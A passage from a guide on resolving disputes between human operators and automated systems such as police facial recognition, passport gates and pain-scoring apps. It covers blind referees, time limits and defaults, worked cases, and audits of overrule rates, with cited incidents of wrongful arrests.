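| Hold any adverse action that can wait | What would harm the subject, and how long it can wait | Staff act first and write reasons later | Reasoning about harm |
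| Seek independent evidence | Which check is quickest and doesn't depend on the disputed evidence | The file holds only more comparisons of the same face | Probability theory and line-up experiments |
| Refer the case blind | Who decides, and what they see first | The referee always sides with the same party | Forensic custom |
| Decide within a set time | The limit and the default | Many cases run out of time | Reasoning about harm |
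| Give reasons and a way to contest | What the subject needs to know | Complaints are too vague to investigate | Law and fairness |
| Record the true outcome | Right, wrong or unknown, and the source | Nearly every entry is "unknown" | Needed for any measurement |

### Before anyone acts

The operator should record her judgement and how sure she is of it. In Hua and colleagues' experiment on viewing times, people were right on 74% of the judgements they called definite and 57% of those they called a guess. After they saw the system's answer, the share of judgements they called definite rose from 34% to 44%. Confidence reported afterwards therefore partly reflects the system's answer.

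A constable can't judge a face before an alert draws her attention to it, but the force can hide the score until she has recorded her view. In the control room, the force can mix in pairs of faces that scored below the threshold, so operators can't assume the system matched every pair they see. At a passport desk, the screen can hide which check failed until the officer has compared the traveller with the photograph. A nurse can write a line about the patient's pain in the notes before opening the pain app.

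The error rate on the screen should be the percentage of similar outputs at that site that were wrong. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 false alerts in a year among more than three million faces, but that is a rate per face rather than per alert. Since telling people a system's accuracy has not made them better judges, the force should also turn the rate per alert into an instruction, such as "If you think a credible alert is wrong, ask the person's name before you let them go."

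The next move depends on what the dispute is about.

| Type of dispute | Example | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| The input is poor | Glare hides half the face | Take a new image, or set the output aside |
| Both judged the same evidence | The officer and the software compared the same two photographs | Look for other evidence and refer the case |
| The operator knows more | The nurse saw how the patient moved yesterday | Write the extra evidence down so that others can weigh it |
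| The record is wrong | The software found the right man, but a court has withdrawn the warrant | Correct the record |

Forensic laboratories make similar distinctions. A comment on a draft American best-practice text, published by the American Academy of Forensic Sciences, separates conflicts over whether evidence is suitable for comparison from conflicts over its source. Christopher Gatlin's case shows why suitability matters. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how police arrested him for an assault after searching with a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. He spent 17 months in jail for a crime he didn't commit. In another case, a detective whose picture of a suspect was too poor to produce results searched instead with a photograph of the actor Woody Harrelson, whom the suspect seemed to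 resemble.

An institution also has to define what counts as a dispute. Under FBI Laboratory policy, fingerprint examiners have a disagreement if they reach different technical decisions and the difference emerges at verification or review. Consultations, in which one examiner looks at a print with another, don't count. Without a clear definition, staff could settle every dispute informally and leave no record for an auditor to check.

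According to evidence given to a committee of the UK Parliament, a street officer decides first whether the alert is reasonable, then whether to approach the person, and only then what action to take. British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), written for a pilot at railway stations, likewise rules out any action based only on an alert. Even a conversation can be unwelcome. The High Court rejected Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo's challenge to the Metropolitan Police in April 2026, but acknowledged in its judgment (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2026) that a false identification may lead to intrusive questioning.

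While a dispute on a ward is unresolved, staff should continue the patient's existing pain relief, avoid moving a limb that might be broken, and call a doctor.

### Evidence and a blind referee

The operator should then look for evidence that could be wrong for different reasons. The US Department of Justice and the Department of Homeland Security advise police to review the top candidates by hand before they focus on one. This helps, but it only adds more face comparisons. The psychologist Fitzgerald (2026) explains in *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong* that, under the FISWG draft, police should not arrest anyone on a facial recognition lead alone or use an eyewitness as the only corroboration.

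A witness may simply pick the closest likeness, as in Robert Dillon's case. A fingerprint lead carries less of this risk, because someone it wrongly implicates has no particular reason to look like the culprit. Fitzgerald also recommends asking when the candidate's photograph was taken and whether the database has others. In two of the Detroit cases he describes, police relied on a photograph from an expired driving licence.

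Written rules don't ensure that anyone weighs the evidence. In New York, a specialist unit checks the image and reviews the matches, and the results count only as leads. Police there still arrested Trevis Williams after a search and a line-up, although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the victim's first description of the suspect, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A form with the question "What evidence points away from this person?" would have made the description harder to overlook.

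If the dispute continues, it should go to a referee who has the authority to decide and doesn't know what the system or the operator concluded. *Resolving latent conflict* (Rairden, Garrett and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar custom among fingerprint examiners, in which a second examiner repeats the analysis, comparison and evaluation. Fitzgerald's checklist for face recognition cases includes whether the second reviewer knew the first one's decision.

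IDEMIA (2025), which sells face recognition software, reproduces a stricter scheme from the World Economic Forum. When a facial expert finds a possible match, two more experts review it blind, and investigators receive it only if all three agree. When the expert finds no match, another expert repeats the search from the start.

Requiring three people to agree also loses true matches. If three people judged independently and were as accurate as the volunteers Edakoth and colleagues tested, all three would accept less than 1% of the false matches in the strictest band, but only 30% of the true ones. Trained experts should lose fewer true matches, though any mistakes they share would let more false ones through.

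A referee who receives only disputes knows that someone disagreed with the system in every case. The institution can prevent this by mixing in cases on which the operator and the system agreed. The referee's answers on those cases will also help reveal mistakes that the operator and the system both made. She should record her view of the images before opening the other evidence, and then decide.

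The referee should be good at the task, which a senior officer may not be. Fitzgerald cites a 2018 study by Heyer and colleagues in which novices got 19% of face comparisons wrong. Professional reviewers who handled one to ten a day got 24% wrong, while those who handled more than 50 got 10% wrong. A sergeant who rarely compares faces is therefore a poor choice of referee, whether the difference comes from practice or from agencies giving most of the work to the people who are best at it.

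### When time runs out

Each setting needs a time limit and a default action, so that a delay doesn't determine the outcome by accident. The default should be the action that is easier to reverse and does less harm if mistaken. The limits below are examples for an institution to adjust.

| Setting | Time limit | What fits into it | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street stop | 5 minutes | Name, documents, a second look from the control room | No arrest on the match. The officer lets the person go and logs the dispute. |
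| Passport desk | 15 minutes, then up to 2 hours in a waiting area | A second document, fingerprints, a colleague's blind comparison | Admit a cooperative traveller if only the face comparison counts against her |
| Ward | 1 hour for an examination, 4 hours for a decision | A doctor's findings, relatives, care notes | Treat the patient as possibly in pain, with relief that a doctor considers safe |
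| Investigation | 14 days | Alibi, phone and payment records, blind review | No arrest or line-up. The lead stays unconfirmed. |

These defaults have drawbacks. When few alerts are false, most of the people constables release under the street rule will be wanted. A force can accept releasing someone who missed a court date, because it can look for them again. If the watchlist lists someone as wanted for serious violence, a supervisor should join by radio at once, and officers should check that person's identity by the quickest lawful means.

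Subjects can also exploit a default that favours them by stalling. An impostor could claim to have lost his other papers and wait for the two hours to pass. The passport rule therefore covers only travellers who cooperate, and an officer who finds anything suspicious besides the face can keep the case open for as long as the law permits.

When the dispute ends, the operator should tell the person what the system reported, what evidence settled the matter and where to complain, and give them a reference number. If an arrest or refusal follows, the person should also be able to obtain both images and the dates they were taken. Detroit's police directive already requires officers to disclose those dates, according to Fitzgerald.

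The record should contain the operator's first judgement, the system's output, the software version, the type of dispute, the other evidence, the referee's blind answer, the decision and the time it took. British Transport Police require staff to log the decision on each alert in the software and to evaluate every deployment afterwards. Because the decision may be wrong, someone also has to update the record when fingerprints, a diagnosis or a court result shows whether the operator or the system was right.

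### Three disputes from start to finish

The woman whose passport gate stayed shut is at the officer's desk. Before the screen shows which check failed, the officer compares the woman's face with her passport photograph and enters "same, probably, scar above lip". The screen then shows that the face comparison failed and that about 99 in 100 travellers rejected at this airport are genuine. The officer classes the dispute as one in which she has more information than the system, because the software shrank the picture and may have lost the scar.

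The officer asks for another document instead of starting a refusal, and the traveller produces a driving licence with a photograph from last year. The officer could admit her now, but the airport refers one in 20 rejected travellers to a colleague as a check, and this traveller is among them. The colleague looks at the three pictures without being told the gate's result or the officer's conclusion, and records that they show the same person. The traveller goes through after nine minutes. The officer explains that the old passport photograph probably caused the problem, suggests renewing the passport, and gives her a reference number in case she wants to complain. A week later, the passport office confirms from a newer photograph on file that the passport is hers, and the airport records the gate's result as wrong.

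On the dementia ward, the nurse writes "probably in pain, left hip, stiffens since yesterday" before he opens the app. The app gives the patient a score of six, in the "no pain" range. The ward's own record, displayed beside the score, shows that doctors found a likely cause of pain in eight of the last 20 patients for whom a nurse had doubted the app's "no pain" result. He notes that he has evidence from yesterday that the app lacks. He leaves the patient in bed, continues her usual medicine and calls a doctor.

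While he waits, the nurse finds a night-shift note about a stumble, and the patient's daughter tells him by phone that her mother normally swings both legs out of bed. The doctor arrives within 40 minutes. The nurse tells her about the stumble and the stiffening, since hiding them could endanger the patient, but he does not tell her his conclusion or the score. The doctor finds the hip tender, writes this down, and only then reads the two answers. She orders an X-ray and paracetamol, well within the four-hour limit. The nurse explains the decision to the daughter and tells her how to ask for a second opinion.

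The X-ray and a later scan are both clear, but the woman relaxes after each of three doses of painkiller and stiffens again as the dose wears off. The nurse records "pain probable, cause unknown". When the ward calculates the app's error rate, it counts this case separately from those in which a scan found an injury.

In the street, the constable looks at the passer-by before she opens the details of the alert, and records that he is probably a different person, judging by his jaw and age. Her phone then shows that about one alert in 208 is false. She has the same evidence as the software, the two faces, so she knows that her impression alone shouldn't decide whether he is the person on the watchlist. She asks his name without detaining him. He gives a name that isn't on the watchlist and shows a bank card in that name.

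An inspector in the control room sees the camera image and the watchlist photograph among several other pairs, and enters "different" for that pair. Suppose the constable's judgement multiplies the odds of a false alert by 8, the card by 18, and the inspector's answer by only 2, because the same features could have misled both officers. The odds rise from 1:207 to 288:207, a 58% chance that the alert is false. After four minutes, the inspector decides against an arrest. The constable explains that a camera had linked the man to a watchlist, and hands him a leaflet with a reference number.

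The system was right. Three weeks later, police arrest the wanted man at his flat and confirm his identity from fingerprints. They find the leaflet in his jacket and his cousin's bank card in his wallet. The watchlist photograph showed him exhausted after two nights in a cell, with a thick beard that hid his jaw. The force records the constable's and the inspector's judgements as wrong and replaces the photograph. It takes no action against either officer, because both followed the procedure and gave reasons that made sense at the time.

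### Why a 2% overrule rate proves nothing

Managers often want one figure that shows whether review works, and the easiest to collect is the share of outputs that operators overrule. In each row below, operators review 10,000 cases and overrule 200 of them, or 2%.

| Situation | System's errors | Errors caught | Right answers overturned | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 98% accurate, operators always right to overrule | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
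| System 98% accurate, some overrules right | 200 | 60 | 140 | 280 |
| System 98% accurate, operators overrule at random | 200 | 4 | 196 | 392 |
| System 99.9% accurate, operators catch every error | 10 | 10 | 190 | 190 |
| System 80% accurate, operators always right to overrule | 2,000 | 200 | 0 | 1,800 |

Operators might override the system in 2% of cases because they review every case correctly, because they press buttons at random, or because the system is very poor and they correct only a few of its errors. A change in the rate is more useful. If it falls from 2% to 0.2% after a new manager arrives and the software stays the same, operators may have stopped checking.

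The accuracy of overrules is more informative, because review makes the results more accurate only if more than half of the overrules are right. In the second row, 30% are right, and errors rise from 200 to 280.

Even if every overrule is right, operators may be missing most errors, as the last row shows. To find the missed errors, auditors need to investigate a random sample of cases in which the operator agreed with the system. Rare errors may not appear in a small sample. If auditors check 300 of the 9,800 agreed cases and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, or about 98 hidden errors.

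The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that the Metropolitan Police's system wrongly flagged ten people in the year to September 2025, and that officers did not stop four of them. If officers let all four go because the faces looked different, they caught 40% of the known false alerts. But ten cases are so few that the true share could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, and some of the four may have disappeared into the crowd. None of the ten was arrested, but the figures don't show how many correct alerts officers rejected.

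Planted errors can provide more cases. An agency could use its own software to choose them, much as Edakoth and colleagues did, from a band of scores starting at its working threshold. The pairs will then resemble the false matches its operators face. The agency should also include true pairs, since an operator could otherwise pass by answering "different" every time.

These results are more reliable for a team than for an individual. An officer who catches 14 of 20 planted errors scores 70%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. The software should reveal each planted case as soon as she has answered, before anyone acts on it. A ward shouldn't plant false scores on its patients, but it can test nurses with recorded videos of people who could rate their own pain.

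These steps all require records. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters between 2012 and 2020, and staff in hundreds of stores followed, confronted or searched customers because of the system's alerts. According to the Federation of American Scientists, federal regulators found that the company had no procedure for tracking false alerts or how employees responded to them, so it could not tell how often the alerts were wrong. Regulators banned it from using the technology in its stores for five years.

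### What lets an operator overrule

An operator with a queue tends to accept the system's output because that is usually quicker. British Transport Police tell planners to weigh the size of a watchlist against the number of staff available to respond to alerts. An airport could similarly exclude disputed cases from its seconds-per-passenger target, so that an officer who asks for a second document doesn't lower her team's score.

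Training should include cases in which the system is wrong and cases in which the operator's first impression is wrong, and operators should learn the correct answer after each one. They also need to practise the procedure, because a constable who has never called the control room about a disputed alert is unlikely to do so for the first time while facing an angry man.

Fear of blame may be a bigger obstacle. When false alerts are as rare as the Metropolitan Police reports, a constable who disputes an alert after comparing faces alone may be wrong about 26 times in 27. If a force disciplined officers for every mistaken dispute, it would discipline nearly everyone who disputed an alert, and the rest would learn to agree with the system. The force would then miss the one case in 27 in which an officer's objection would have protected an innocent person.

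A fair rule protects an operator who followed the steps and recorded a reason, whatever the outcome. Managers should investigate operators who wrongly agreed with the system as thoroughly as those who wrongly disagreed, because otherwise agreeing is always safer for the operator. Supervisors should be able to add to the record but not delete it. This would have made it harder to keep the Reno detective's doubts about Jason Killinger's arrest out of the file.

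This protection shouldn't cover an operator who overrules the system without giving a reason or follows it without looking. If an operator keeps doing badly on planted cases after more training, the institution should give her other work. This reassignment isn't a punishment, since some careful people are poor at comparing faces.

### When to suspend the system

Repeated disputes can show that the fault lies in the system rather than in individual cases. An institution should decide in advance how many errors will lead it to pause the system, because managers who have paid for a system will find reasons to wait. If a force expects one false alert in 200 and its vans produce 400 alerts a month, it should expect two false alerts a month. Six or more would occur by chance in about one month in 60, so six is a reasonable point at which to stop and investigate.

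British Transport Police's engineers record the system's calibration before a deployment, at intervals during it and after any change. If disputes begin an hour after someone moves a camera, the force can limit the pause to that camera and keep the others running.

Some faults produce no disputes. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the force paused its use of live facial recognition after a study found that the cameras were significantly more likely to identify Black people than people of other ethnic groups. An operator who reviews one alert at a time can hardly notice such a pattern, especially if many of the alerts are correct. The ICO therefore wants every force to test routinely for bias from the software's design, its training data or the choice of people on the watchlist, according to Sky News' *Essex Police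 pauses use of live facial recognition cameras* (2026).

Essex Police last used the cameras on 26 August 2025, and after an audit the ICO called for the force to reduce the risks before using them again, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026) noted that by March 2026 the force had revised its policies, updated the software and was preparing to resume. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* describes new assessments by the National Physical Laboratory and Cambridge University that could support a relaunch.

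Independent tests of this kind are a sensible condition for restarting any system. They should include both the cases that went wrong and new ones, because an update can fix the known errors and introduce others. Someone who doesn't run the system should approve the restart. Until then, staff have to work without the system, so an airport needs enough officers to check passports by hand, and nurses need to stay in practice at assessing pain by observation.
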